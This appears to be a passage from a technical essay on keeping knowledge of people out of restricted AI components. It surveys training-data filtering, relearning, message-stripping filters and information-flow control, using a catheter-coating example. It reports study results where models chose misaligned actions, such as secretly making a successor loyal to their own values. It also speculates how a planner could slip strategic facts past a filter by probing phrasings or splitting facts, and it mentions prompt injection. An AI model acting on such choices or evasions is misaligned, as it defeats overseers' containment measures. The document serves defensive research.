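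Newer methods filter training text more finely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep biology. Most filters discard whole documents, but theirs labelled individual tokens and, in its most effective form, replaced the medical ones with a placeholder. The labelling was meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just the word "catheter".

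Ordinary training would have brought the largest model to the same skill at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in other subjects. A coating component trained this way might have no information about what a catheter is for until a brief supplied it.

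Such a model could still recognize medical text. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it separated medical from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. It had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Developers might use this to teach a restricted component to set aside passages about people. But remarks about people appear throughout ordinary technical writing and don't stand out from it as clearly as medicine does from other subjects.

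Other researchers have removed text about AI, the part of strategic knowledge that concerns a system's own situation. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out discussion of AI systems and of hostile non-human minds in fiction, about 9% of the main training data, but deliberately kept basic knowledge of AI. In other versions they left the data unfiltered and added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly or well. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios. One action was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model's values.

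| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the documents' effect spread to new situations. After further training as assistants, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases and the unfiltered model in 34%.

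The results show what the models tended to choose, but they don't show that the filtered model failed to understand the scenarios. Each question described the situation in full, so even a model that had read little about AI could learn from the question that it was designing its own successor. The most effective treatment also added information about AI systems and the people who oversee them, which the developers of a restricted component would want to leave out.

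Removing knowledge of people from training data would be far harder than removing knowledge of weapons, medicine or AI. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and fails for broad tendencies such as toxic language. Understanding of people comes from almost everything people write. Even in a chemistry paper, chemists thank colleagues, answer critics and argue that their problem matters.

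A model can learn from a few traces in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany despite a filter for later material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly thorough filtering.

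Training a component to follow instructions can also bring back what the filter removed. Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts and took their first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version ended up answering in lists, as a modern assistant would. Training a restricted component to please its users would similarly teach it something about them.

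Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, worked out how much of a skill survives an imperfect filter. In their main experiment, chess models read complete games but received no training signal for some or all of the moves that answered a check. For this skill the results fitted a simple relation:

odds with filtering ÷ odds with full training = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

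Here the odds are those of a legal reply to check, f is the fraction of the skill's training examples that the filter leaves in, and τ is how much the rest of the training helps, relative to the skill's own examples. Early in training, τ was about 0.15, so a filter that missed a tenth of the examples (f = 0.1) would leave the odds at about 22% of their unfiltered value, and a perfect filter would leave them at 13%. Later, τ fell to about 0.015, which lowers those figures to 11% for the imperfect filter and 1.5% for the perfect one. The gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model therefore widens as both improve, but the examples that slip through account for a growing share of what the filtered model can do.

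The same relation predicted how well a 7-billion-parameter language model knew the capitals of countries, but it was much less accurate for several other skills unless the researchers adjusted it to the data. Nobody has estimated τ for knowledge of people in a model trained on science.

Some models have learned without text about people. Protein language models, for example, train on the amino acid sequences that make up proteins. A planner could not tell such a model about a committee, because the model cannot read sentences. It is harder to keep knowledge of people out of a component that has to understand requests written in English. Learning enough English to do this probably gives the component many of the concepts from which a planner could build the others.

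### How long supplied knowledge lasts

When a context ends, the component loses any fact it received only through that context, unless something saves it. If the next coating job starts fresh, the planner has to mention the committee again. A single job can still be long enough for the component to use the fact many times.

Stored memory lasts longer, but it also reaches the component through its context. The harness saves a note and adds it to the context of a later job, where the component reads it as new. Someone can inspect, correct or delete the note. A well-written note might also be more useful than the original brief, since an agent that records what worked may add the explanation that the component lacked.

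There is little evidence on how much AI systems gain from earlier tasks. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests 12 systems on six sequences of related tasks and gives higher scores to those that accumulate knowledge. The top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 learning from its context, earned an average reward of only 0.196. The same model running in Claude Code earned 0.185, and its average gain from experience was no larger. If these results are typical, a component with a memory would improve only modestly from one job to the next. However, single facts are much easier to reuse than lessons about how to do a task, so these results are weak evidence of how well a component would reuse facts.

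Knowledge lasts longest if developers later train the component on transcripts of its own work. Training changes the component's parameters, so the knowledge is available in every job without a note that has to be read and could be deleted.

A model may need very little text to learn a subject that was left out of its training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then trained the finished models on medical articles. The largest needed only 100,000 tokens, the length of 200 briefs of 500 tokens each, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

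Their own method made this harder by regularly adjusting the model during the original training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens, or about 4,000 briefs, to catch up. A standard unlearning method applied after training raised the requirement to only 150,000 tokens. So developers who had trained on the wrong transcripts could not count on unlearning to remove the knowledge.

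These figures seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted relearning the missing biology when trained on 305 million tokens of it. The two experiments measured different things, which probably explains much of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict medical writing, and it could improve quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts, which might each appear only a few times in the new text. A component trained on its transcripts would probably learn the planner's writing habits first. It could also learn the facts about a regular customer fairly soon, because the briefs would keep repeating them.

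The missing skill can return quickly because the model has already learned much of what it needs from other material. When Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for replies to check, their most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the examples that an untrained model would have needed, or between 3.1% and 7.5% including a short warm-up. Even before the signal was restored, the models could rank the legal replies almost as well as fully trained ones. They mostly failed to rule out moves that ignored the check.

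The filtered models also needed fewer examples as they improved. Marosi and Antal compared each one with a fully trained counterpart at the same general level. Beyond a certain point, each rise in the counterpart's odds of a legal reply by a factor of about 2.7 came with a tenfold drop in the number of examples the filtered model needed to acquire the skill. A 7-billion-parameter model regained the programming language Rust in a similar way. Outside ordinary language, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained without viral proteins caught up completely on tests about viruses after training on the withheld data.

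However, replies to check have a lot in common with the rest of chess. To see how much this mattered, Marosi and Antal also taught the models a scrambled rule, in which the correct reply to each check was a different move, chosen arbitrarily. The two rules were equally hard for an untrained model to learn, but the filtered models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many examples for the scrambled rule as for the real one. For a component trained on chemistry, human behaviour might be more like the scrambled rule, because the component would have the general ability to learn but less relevant knowledge to build on. It would learn faster if its chemistry papers had taught it more about the people who wrote them.

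Developers can avoid all this by never training on the transcripts, or by keeping only designs and test results. But they would lose useful information about where the component went wrong. The most instructive transcripts would often be those in which it misread a request, and in those the planner is also most likely to have explained what the customer wanted and why.

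## Does removing names, details and motives from messages work?

A component cannot remember or learn from a fact that never reaches it, so a firm might try stripping, which means removing or rewriting parts of a message before the component sees it. Privacy researchers have built several filters that do this. In tests, the filters removed most of the private data they detected and usually left the message usable. They were much worse at detecting information with no fixed format, which includes most strategic knowledge.

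### Editing the coating brief

A stripping filter intercepts each message before it reaches the recipient. It detects items that might be sensitive, checks whether this recipient needs each one, and changes those the recipient doesn't need. Li and Xu's software, ToolMinimize, can change an item in four ways: by removing it, generalising it (a city instead of a street address), replacing it with a harmless value in the same format (a made-up email address) or truncating it (a five-digit US postcode instead of the nine-digit version).

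A careful human editor might treat the coating firm's brief like this:

| Item in the brief | What a chemist needs | Treatment | What the component receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone catheters | The material and conditions of use | Generalise | Silicone tubing in contact with urine at body temperature |
| No bacterial growth for 30 days | All of it | Keep | The same words |
| "Our previous coating" peeled off after ten days in salt water | The test result | Generalise | "An earlier coating" peeled off after ten days in salt water |
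| The silver limit the regulator accepted last time | The number | Substitute | The number |
| Low unit cost | A ceiling | Substitute | A maximum cost |
| The committee's refusal and its March decision | Nothing | Remove | Nothing |
| A summary to reassure the committee | Nothing | Remove | Nothing |

The editor could also shorten a file path that names the customer and the tender to just `peel-test-3.csv`, as long as the harness could still find the file.

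The edited brief contains everything a chemist needs and replaces two vague requirements with numbers. But someone had to look up those numbers and know what conditions a catheter must withstand. The component could still infer that the tube goes inside a body, that somebody cares about cost and that an earlier attempt failed. A general-purpose model writes the summary for the committee as a separate job, and would probably do it better than the component.

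### Deciding what the recipient needs

The human editor drew on knowledge of both coatings and hospital purchasing. ToolMinimize relies mostly on the tool's schema, where developers can mark the minimum fields and level of detail the tool needs. If they haven't, the software treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. It also has special rules for common tools, such as reducing the location in a weather query to a city.

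The software gives each call a privacy cost:

PC = Σ S × E × N

The sum runs over every private item the software detects. S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 for contextual hints to 4 for health, financial and directly identifying information. E is exposure, which is 0.2 if the tool runs on the user's own device, 0.5 if it belongs to the same provider, 0.8 if it belongs to an outside company bound by contract and 1 if it belongs to one that isn't. N is 1 if the recipient doesn't need the item and 0 if it does.

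For the user who asks about the weather near their cancer hospital, the agent sends the hospital's name (S = 4), street address (3) and postcode (3) to a weather service that is not under contract. The service needs none of these, so the total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. ToolMinimize replaces all three with "New York, NY". The service needs a city, so N is 0 and the total falls to 0.

Parts of this formula would fit a restricted component poorly. The same address would score only 5 if the weather service belonged to the agent's own provider, but the coating firm is worried about a recipient inside its own system. The value of N also depends on the field an item appears in. A planner's brief is usually sent in a required text field, so the remark about the committee would count as necessary and score zero. Li and Xu had this problem with emails, whose text scored zero even when it mentioned the user's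 recent job loss. They added an optional step in which GPT-4o judges whether each detected item is essential to the task.

Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, uses a policy that lists which agents may see each protected fact, and hides the fact from all the others. This suits the coating firm well, because the agent writing the summary needs to know about the committee's objection and the chemistry component should not receive it. However, RECONS can identify the recipient only for messages between agents and for reads from shared memory. If the harness logged the planner's request as an ordinary tool call, RECONS would apply a general rule for that type of fact instead. A firm would also have to write its own policy, whereas the test scenarios included one.

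Another approach is to test which details the recipient can do without. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of a prompt that still produced a good answer. They could keep each private item, make it vaguer or delete it. They first tested the items one at a time, and kept any item if the answer failed both when they deleted it and when they made it vaguer. Then they started from the least revealing version that remained and restored detail step by step until the answer was good enough. Before judging answers to open-ended requests, they replaced the placeholders with the original details, so a letter addressed to "[NAME1]" could still count as a good answer.

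When GPT-5 answered real, open-ended prompts, 85.7% of the private items in them could be removed and another 8.6% could be made vaguer. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, only 19.3% could be removed and 69.7% had to stay unchanged. More capable models seem better at working around missing information. It is hard to say where a restricted component would fall in this range, because it might be excellent at chemistry but have too little general knowledge to guess what a vague instruction meant.

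Trials can be slow, because a message with n sensitive items has up to 3ⁿ versions. The seven items in the coating table would allow 2,187, though the search stops at the first version that works. As a shortcut, Zhou and colleagues asked the models to predict which items they could do without. The models did poorly, and tended to make an item vaguer when they could have dropped it. A planner told to send only what the component needs may therefore misjudge what that is.

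### How much the filters removed

Li and Xu tried ToolMinimize on 307 live tool calls from three models. It cut the privacy cost by 81.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 90.0% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude Sonnet. With the extra step by GPT-4o, the reductions ranged from 85.1% to 95.6%. In 15 scenarios where one agent delegated work to another, the privacy cost of the messages between them fell from 12.60 to 0.

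These figures cover only the items that the software detected. Any private fact it missed reached the tool unchanged and was left out of the measured exposure, both before and after removal. The basic version found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a tool for recognising names raised this to 73.9%. The real reduction in exposure is therefore smaller than the reported one, and a measured exposure of zero means only that the software found nothing left to remove.

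El Yagoubi and colleagues placed a simpler filter, which they call an interceptor, on agents' messages and shared memory in 120 of their scenarios. Leakage through these internal channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. With so few scenarios, the true rate with the filter could plausibly be between 0.4% and 6.8%, but even 6.8% would be a large improvement.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested RECONS on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it. They counted 34,581 places where a protected fact appeared and should have stayed hidden. Without a filter, 96.7% of these facts reached a recipient with no permission to see them. RECONS reduced this to 29.25%.

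The interceptor removed a larger share of the leaks, probably because its task was easier. It used the benchmark's own list of protected fields, while RECONS had to find the protected facts itself. When Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a version of blanket redaction that also relied on a detector, 28.3% of the protected facts still got through. A firm can list its customers' names in advance but would struggle to list every remark that might reveal what a customer wants.

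Placing a filter on the internal link is essential. El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested common defences on a set of attack-free scenarios.

| Defence | Leak rate, final outputs | Leak rate, internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instructions | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |
| Output sanitiser | 1% | 31% |

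The output sanitiser almost eliminated leaks to users but had no effect on internal messages, because they did not pass through it. A firm that bought one of these products to protect its customers would get almost no protection for its restricted component.

### What happens to the work

Li and Xu report that ToolMinimize achieved its reductions with "100% task validity", meaning that every rewritten call had arguments the tool would accept and kept every field marked as necessary. This measure doesn't show whether the tool did what the user wanted. When they ran 20 of the tasks against mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. All four failures were requests for directions from which the software had removed an address the map service needed. On 50 scenarios that they had not tailored to the software, the share with valid arguments fell to 60%.

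The same could happen to a coating request. If ToolMinimize removed the silver limit because it appeared in an optional field, the call would still be valid, and the component could return a coating that no regulator would accept. The design would look complete, so a human or another agent might not notice the problem until much later.

Rewriting still leaves far more calls usable than blocking does. Li and Xu compared their software with a filter that stops any call containing highly sensitive data on its way to an outside company. The filter left slightly less private data in circulation, but only 3% of the scenarios ended with usable calls. Blocking the coating brief would keep knowledge of the committee from the component, but the component would then have no task to carry out.

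El Yagoubi and colleagues found that task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9% when their interceptor was switched on. Most of the extra failures came in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data.

Ogundoyin and Ikram give two very different figures for how much removing information lowers task success. In their review of earlier work, they credit El Yagoubi and colleagues with finding that blanket redaction lowers it by 30–65 points. Later in the paper, they put the loss at 4.7 points. The smaller figure comes from the interceptor. The larger one appears to come from misreading a separate test on 50 scenarios, in which the agents could share no sensitive data. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that success in that test dropped *to* 35–65%. If it had started near 78.6%, the loss would have been roughly 14 to 44 points.

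Even after this correction, a total ban harms task performance several times as much as the interceptor did. The interceptor hid only the fields outside each scenario's permitted set, so agents kept the few facts their tasks required. A total ban removes those facts too, which in the coating brief would be like deleting the silver limit along with the regulator.

RECONS makes a similar distinction, and its main advantage over cruder filters is in what it preserves.

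| Filter | Protected facts that still got through | Permitted disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a standard tool for removing personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted facts, whoever receives them | 29.81% | 100% |

The gap between 94.1% and 20.5% is impressive, but it comes from 303 permitted disclosures in only 10 of the 405 scenarios. The paper also lists 0% for the run with no filter, which seems inconsistent with its own definition, since nothing had removed the permitted facts. The last row suggests that the benefit came mostly from having a list of permitted facts at all. Checking the recipient as well lowered leakage by about half a point but blocked a few legitimate disclosures.

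Recipient checks might matter more for a restricted component than they did in this test. Few facts in these scenarios were permitted for one agent and forbidden for another, but the coating firm would want its sales agent and its chemistry component to receive very different information. Ogundoyin and Ikram also didn't measure how many tasks the agents finished, so RECONS can't be compared with the interceptor's 73.9%.

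Giving a component less information can sometimes improve its work. In *CodeDelegator* (2026), each coding agent starts with an empty context and receives only its specification and the inputs chosen for it. In a pilot study for that system, longer contexts were associated with lower success on both easy and hard tasks, which the paper attributes to irrelevant history from earlier subtasks. If the same is true of coating jobs, a chemistry component might do better without the paragraph about the committee.

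Replies that lack detail cause more trouble than requests that do. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that systems in which one agent hands web searches to others were not consistently more accurate than a single agent. The searching agents' failures and supporting sources often did not reach the agent in charge, so it had difficulty recovering from errors or recognising correct answers. Telling the searching agents to report their failures helped only a little. A firm that also filtered the coating component's replies might delete the explanation of why the silver limit and the 30 days are incompatible.

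### What the filters missed

RECONS let 10,116 protected facts through. Its detector, the first step, missed 9,657 of them (95.5%). In another 452 cases, it found the fact but could not identify the recipient. The remaining seven facts were still recognisable after RECONS rewrote or deleted them. Better rewriting would therefore have prevented almost none of these leaks.

Detection depended heavily on the type of fact. RECONS missed or let through 17.6% of names, addresses and similar details, and 23.3% of items with a recognisable format, such as account numbers. It missed or let through 55.7% of facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses, legal strategies and internal assessments. The committee's objection to the price is in this last group.

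A detector's failures are easier to fix when the details it misses share a format. During development, the RECONS detector found only 19.6% of local phone numbers until Ogundoyin and Ikram added one rule for the format, which raised the figure to 99.3%. No such rule exists for a purpose. "The committee said no on price", "we lost the tender last year" and "cheaper this time, please" all point to the same event but share no word that a rule could match.

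Paraphrase causes the same difficulty even for ordinary private data. It accounted for 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified. On their labelled passages, simple pattern-matching caught only 8% of leaks, and adding tools that recognise names and structured identifiers raised this to 18%. They needed a language model acting as a judge to catch most of the rest.

Ogundoyin and Ikram's results suggest caution about relying on such a judge. In a small trial, their judge recognised 39 of 40 protected facts and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless passages. Yet in the full test, more than half of the facts that depend on meaning still leaked, probably in part because the judge did not read tool arguments or tool results. Tool arguments had the highest leak rate of any channel, at 43.9%.

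Rewriting a motive is also harder than replacing a number. A vague version often still conveys the motive. For example, "the customer has concerns about value" is only slightly less informative than the original complaint about price. In another case, RECONS changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", and its own judge scored the new version 0.8, where 0.5 or more counts as a disclosure. In a sample of 35 rewrites, 27 passed the check at the first attempt. The other eight each failed three times, so RECONS deleted the text.

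Deletion can give information away too. An early version of RECONS sometimes replaced deleted text with the name of the protected field. The equivalent in the coating brief would be replacing the committee's objection with "[reason for rejection]", which reveals that someone rejected something. Li and Xu likewise warn that "generalization may signal concealment". If a placeholder appears only in jobs for customers who have refused a product before, the component could learn to recognise those jobs. It might also infer that somebody edits its messages, and so learn something about its own situation. A form that looks the same for every job would avoid much of this, but it would also narrow the interface.

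Consistent pseudonyms can also let a component build up knowledge of a customer. RECONS always replaces the same name with the same invented one, which keeps records usable. A coating component with a memory could then learn that "Customer 7" wants something cheaper every February. A new pseudonym for each job would prevent this, but the component could no longer link earlier test results to the same customer's equipment.

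Some disclosures can't be detected in any single message. Li and Xu disguised private data in ten ways, and their software detected all but one, a value split across several fields. A planner could accidentally split information like this by mentioning a hospital in a file name, a price in the brief and a deadline in an error message. Replies to questions are especially hard to filter. If the planner answers "yes" to the component's guess about a buyer, a filter that reads one message at a time would find nothing to remove.

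### The filter's own knowledge of people

A filter can find a phone number by its format. Recognising that "decides again in March" is strategic requires some knowledge of what a purchasing committee does and how someone could use the date to influence it. Before tuning, the rules and name-recognition tools in RECONS found only 36% of the facts that are sensitive because of their meaning. Its developers used a language model for the rest, as Li and Xu did for the text of emails. In Patil and colleagues' experiment, too, agents protected a divided secret much better when they reasoned about what the questioner knew and wanted.

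An effective filter for strategic knowledge therefore needs a human model. Developers who built the filter into the restricted component would put back the knowledge they had left out. The filter has to be a separate system that reads the full message before the component does, and the component must have no access to the filter's workings.

The filter also needs knowledge of the component's field. ToolMinimize detected private data in four of 20 harmless scenarios and rewrote two of them. Technical writing offers many more chances for such mistakes because scientists name methods after people. A filter might delete the names from "Kirby–Bauer test", a standard way of measuring how well a substance stops bacteria, and leave the component to guess which test the customer requires. The best filter for the coating brief would have knowledge of chemistry, hospital purchasing and what the component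 can infer from both, which would make it a very capable general-purpose model, much like the planner.

A filter that runs on the planner's own model would be convenient but would probably share its blind spots. If the planner doesn't treat a meeting date as sensitive, a second copy of the same model may not either. Any such filter also takes the design further from what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, because a second system that models humans would then help turn human wishes into technical problems.

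How much this matters depends on why the planner over-shares. If it does so only to be helpful, a competent filter should catch many of its lapses, and the rest will be more or less accidental. A planner that deliberately passed strategic knowledge to the component would be much harder to filter. It could learn which phrasings the filter passes, or split a fact across messages, and a filter based on the same model might share its goal. None of these experiments tested a sender that deliberately tried to get information past the filter to a restricted component, although half of El Yagoubi and colleagues' scenarios included attacks by outsiders.

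Developers need to trust the filter less if they limit what it may write. A filter that composes new text could add information that the planner left out, especially if it has access to the firm's files. A filter that can only delete items, or replace them from an approved list, can add far less. Its choice of what to delete can still carry a little information, up to 7 bits per message if there are seven items to keep or remove. The component could use those bits only if it had learned what the pattern of deletions meant.

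The filter's records need protection as well. ToolMinimize logs the score of every call, and RECONS keeps an audit trail of its decisions, so that people can check for mistakes. A full record of what was deleted for a restricted component would bring together the committee's objections, the customers' plans and the reviewers' habits from every job. If the harness stored that record in the agents' shared memory, the component could read everything the filter had removed.

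## How narrow can the interface be while the component stays useful?

A filter has to find strategic remarks in text that the planner has already written. Developers can avoid much of this work by using a narrow interface, which accepts only fixed kinds of values, such as numbers, formulas or choices from a list, and no free text. If a coating request consists of a material, a temperature and a few limits, a helpful planner has no place to mention the purchasing committee, but it also has no place to add a requirement that the interface's designers didn't foresee.

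### Forms and menus

The simplest narrow interface is a form, plus a program that rejects any message that doesn't fit it. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent that checks its subagents' replies against a schema supplied by the agent that delegates the work. If a reply doesn't match, the software returns a description of the error and has the subagent try again, up to a set number of times. The check was meant to give later programs consistent data, but developers could run the same check on requests to a restricted component.

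The coating request might then look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Kind of value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Material to coat | Menu | Silicone |
| Surrounding fluid | Menu | Synthetic urine |
| Temperature | Number, °C | 37 |
| Minimum time without bacterial growth | Number, days | 30 |
| Minimum time in salt water without peeling | Number, days | 30 |
| Maximum silver release | Number, µg per cm² per day | 0.4 |
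| Maximum cost of materials | Number, cents per cm² | 2 |

The component's job is to find a coating x that satisfies four conditions in the stated fluid and temperature:

growth-free days(x) ≥ 30, days before peeling(x) ≥ 30, silver release(x) ≤ 0.4, cost(x) ≤ 2

A form also preserves the force of a requirement. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how restrictions weaken as agents hand work to one another in prose. For example, a summary can drop a restriction or turn an instruction to stop into a caveat. In the coating form, a maximum stays a maximum no matter how many agents pass it on.

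A single box for notes would let information about the committee through again, even if every other field on the form were narrow. Numbers need restricting too, because a long string of decimal places could encode a message. Rounding to two significant figures would remove most of that capacity, and few engineering limits need more precision.

A word limit on free text is a poor substitute for a form, because it would restrict a capable planner less than a weak one. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had one model summarise long documents for another and estimated how much information each summary conveyed. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 wrote summaries 4.6 times as concise as those of the 1.5-billion version, and conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token.

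### Rules about where data may go

Something still has to fill in the form with values such as the silver limit, which comes from a regulatory file, most of which is unsuitable for the component. Information-flow control handles this by labeling data and checking the labels before the data moves.

Two recent systems, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) and Microsoft's FIDES, apply the idea to AI agents. Their designers wanted to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an agent will obey them. Neither group set out to prevent ordinary over-sharing.

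*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how CaMeL works. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted documents and extracts values from them. An interpreter runs the plan, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before every tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the same design mathematically. In its example, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address remains marked as untrusted wherever it goes. A malicious sentence in the email cannot change the subject or body of the message the agent sends.

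This separation would help the coating firm for a different reason. A planner that never reads the customer's emails cannot copy them into a brief. It could still write a plan to copy the silver limit from the regulatory file into the right field, and the interpreter would carry it out.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES. One of its labels lists who may read a piece of data, and anything derived from two pieces is open only to readers on both lists. Suppose the planner and the sales agent may read the customer's emails, and the chemistry component may join them in reading the old peel test. The permitted readers of a brief that draws on both are

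{planner, sales} ∩ {planner, sales, chemistry} = {planner, sales}

The software would therefore refuse to send the brief to the chemistry component. This rule does not depend on recognising sensitive wording, which was the weakest part of the filters.

Applied strictly, it would also block most useful work. Costa and colleagues assume that whatever a model writes may depend on everything it has read, so a planner that had opened one customer email could no longer brief the component. FIDES can avoid this by storing restricted data in named variables, which the planner passes on without seeing their contents. It can also have a quarantined model respond to a question about a variable with an answer of a fixed type. FIDES ranks these types by how much information they can carry, from least to most: yes-or-no answers, menu choices and free text. The firm's policy could then let one number leave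 the regulatory file but block any sentence from it.

Variables are enough when the same steps work whatever the data contain, as in copying the peel-test results into the request. Deciding whether the customer's latest email calls for a cheaper coating requires giving the planner some information about the email's contents, though a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model might be enough.

Hiding data from a planner makes it less able to complete tasks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. Without security rules, an ordinary planner completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, and FIDES completed 61%. The paper's introduction gives this loss as only 6.3%, which doesn't match its detailed results. With the rules on, the ordinary planner fell to 42% and FIDES to 50%, and none of the attacks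 succeeded. A planner that could pass variables on but never look inside them completed about 46%, with or without the rules.

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less. The test also left out typed answers, which Costa and colleagues judged unnecessary for most of the tasks. It therefore doesn't measure how much a typed connection would reduce a component's usefulness.

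FIDES would need several changes before it could protect a restricted component. By default it treats the user's request as public, so a planner told to win back the hospital group could repeat that goal to the chemistry component. It also checks labels before tool calls but not before queries to a model, and here the component to protect is a model. The firm would have to label its own requests and treat the component as an outside reader. Even then, the labels would track copied data but not what the component could infer from the order of events. For example, if the firm requests a new coating only after the committee refuses one, each request is evidence of a refusal.

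### Exchanges in mathematics and protein design

In computer-checked mathematics, the entire task can be a formal statement, which gives the assumptions and the conclusion in a language that a proof-checking program such as Lean can read. If a proof fails, Lean reports where and why. Neither the task nor the feedback has to mention a person.

In practice, the agents in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* received much more, including background notes and files. The exchange kept to a narrow subject but allowed many formats. The first attempts to prove the project's main theorem from the literature used a single review article, which was not enough, so the researchers supplied the source files of the original papers. Those files would normally include the physicists' names and their reasons for caring about the result. Two of the agent roles could also search the web.

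The agents could do the technical work through the formal interface, but a person still had to check that they were proving the intended statements. Early in the project, the agents assumed that two normalisation conditions held together, which is true only for a small class of the objects they were studying. Lean accepted the proof because the theorem was correct, though narrower than the one the physicists wanted. Correcting the assumption meant reorganising many later arguments. A human supervisor caught errors like this by reading a plain-language version of the mathematics in six rounds of review, finding 10–30 issues in each. The supervisor identified which statements were wrong and left the repairs to the agents.

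Formal statements reveal a little about the people who want them. The researchers had to add the assumption that a chain of particles contains at least one particle, because the agents had spent about 2,000 lines of code on empty cases that no physicist cares about. A component could learn from such assumptions which cases its users consider meaningful. A long series of statements would also show the direction of a research programme. This strategic knowledge is very weak and would be of little use for influencing anyone.

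Exchanges are even sparser in protein design. Swanson and colleagues' Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents, planned the redesign of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Their pipeline included a structure predictor, which takes the amino acid sequences of proteins and returns a predicted shape with confidence scores, without needing any information about the pandemic.

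The format stops the planner from adding remarks about people, but a sequence can still identify its subject. A reader with enough knowledge of proteins would recognise the virus's spike protein, and the mutations could show which variant it came from and roughly when that variant was circulating. A nanobody paired with it suggests that somebody wants to block the virus. A structure predictor has no use for these clues, but a broader scientific model might infer this from them.

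### What limited communication costs

Experiments with pairs of language models give some idea of how much performance suffers when one model does not see everything the other has read. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reduce the cost of answering questions about long documents. A small model, Llama 8B, read the document on the user's own computer. GPT-4o, in the cloud, had the question, but its only information about the document came from the small model.

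In the first version, the two models chatted. In the second, GPT-4o wrote code that divided the work into many small jobs, each with one instruction and one part of the document. The small model either declined a job or returned an answer, an explanation and a citation in fixed fields.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Accuracy on scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole document | 72.4% | 59.8% |
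| Llama 8B works alone | 44.4% | 53.8% |
| Free chat between the two | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| Small jobs with structured answers | 70.9% | 58.2% |

Averaged across financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, free chat was 87% as accurate as GPT-4o reading everything, and the structured jobs were 97.9% as accurate. On scientific papers, free chat did worse than the small model alone. Structure evidently helped more than free conversation, partly because small models follow one simple instruction much better than several at once.

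This is encouraging for narrow interfaces, but the connection was only moderately narrow. The explanations and citations were free text, and GPT-4o's input still included what the user wanted to find out. Narayan and colleagues were trying to save money, so they did not measure how much the answers revealed.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system designed for privacy. A trusted local model rewrites a user's request without personal details, sends it to a stronger outside model, and combines the reply with the original request. In a test on 237 real requests, the system's final answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer 85.5% of the time, and the system revealed 7.5% of the private details. GPT-4o-mini reached 88.2% with the full requests and 77.2% with the personal details blacked out.

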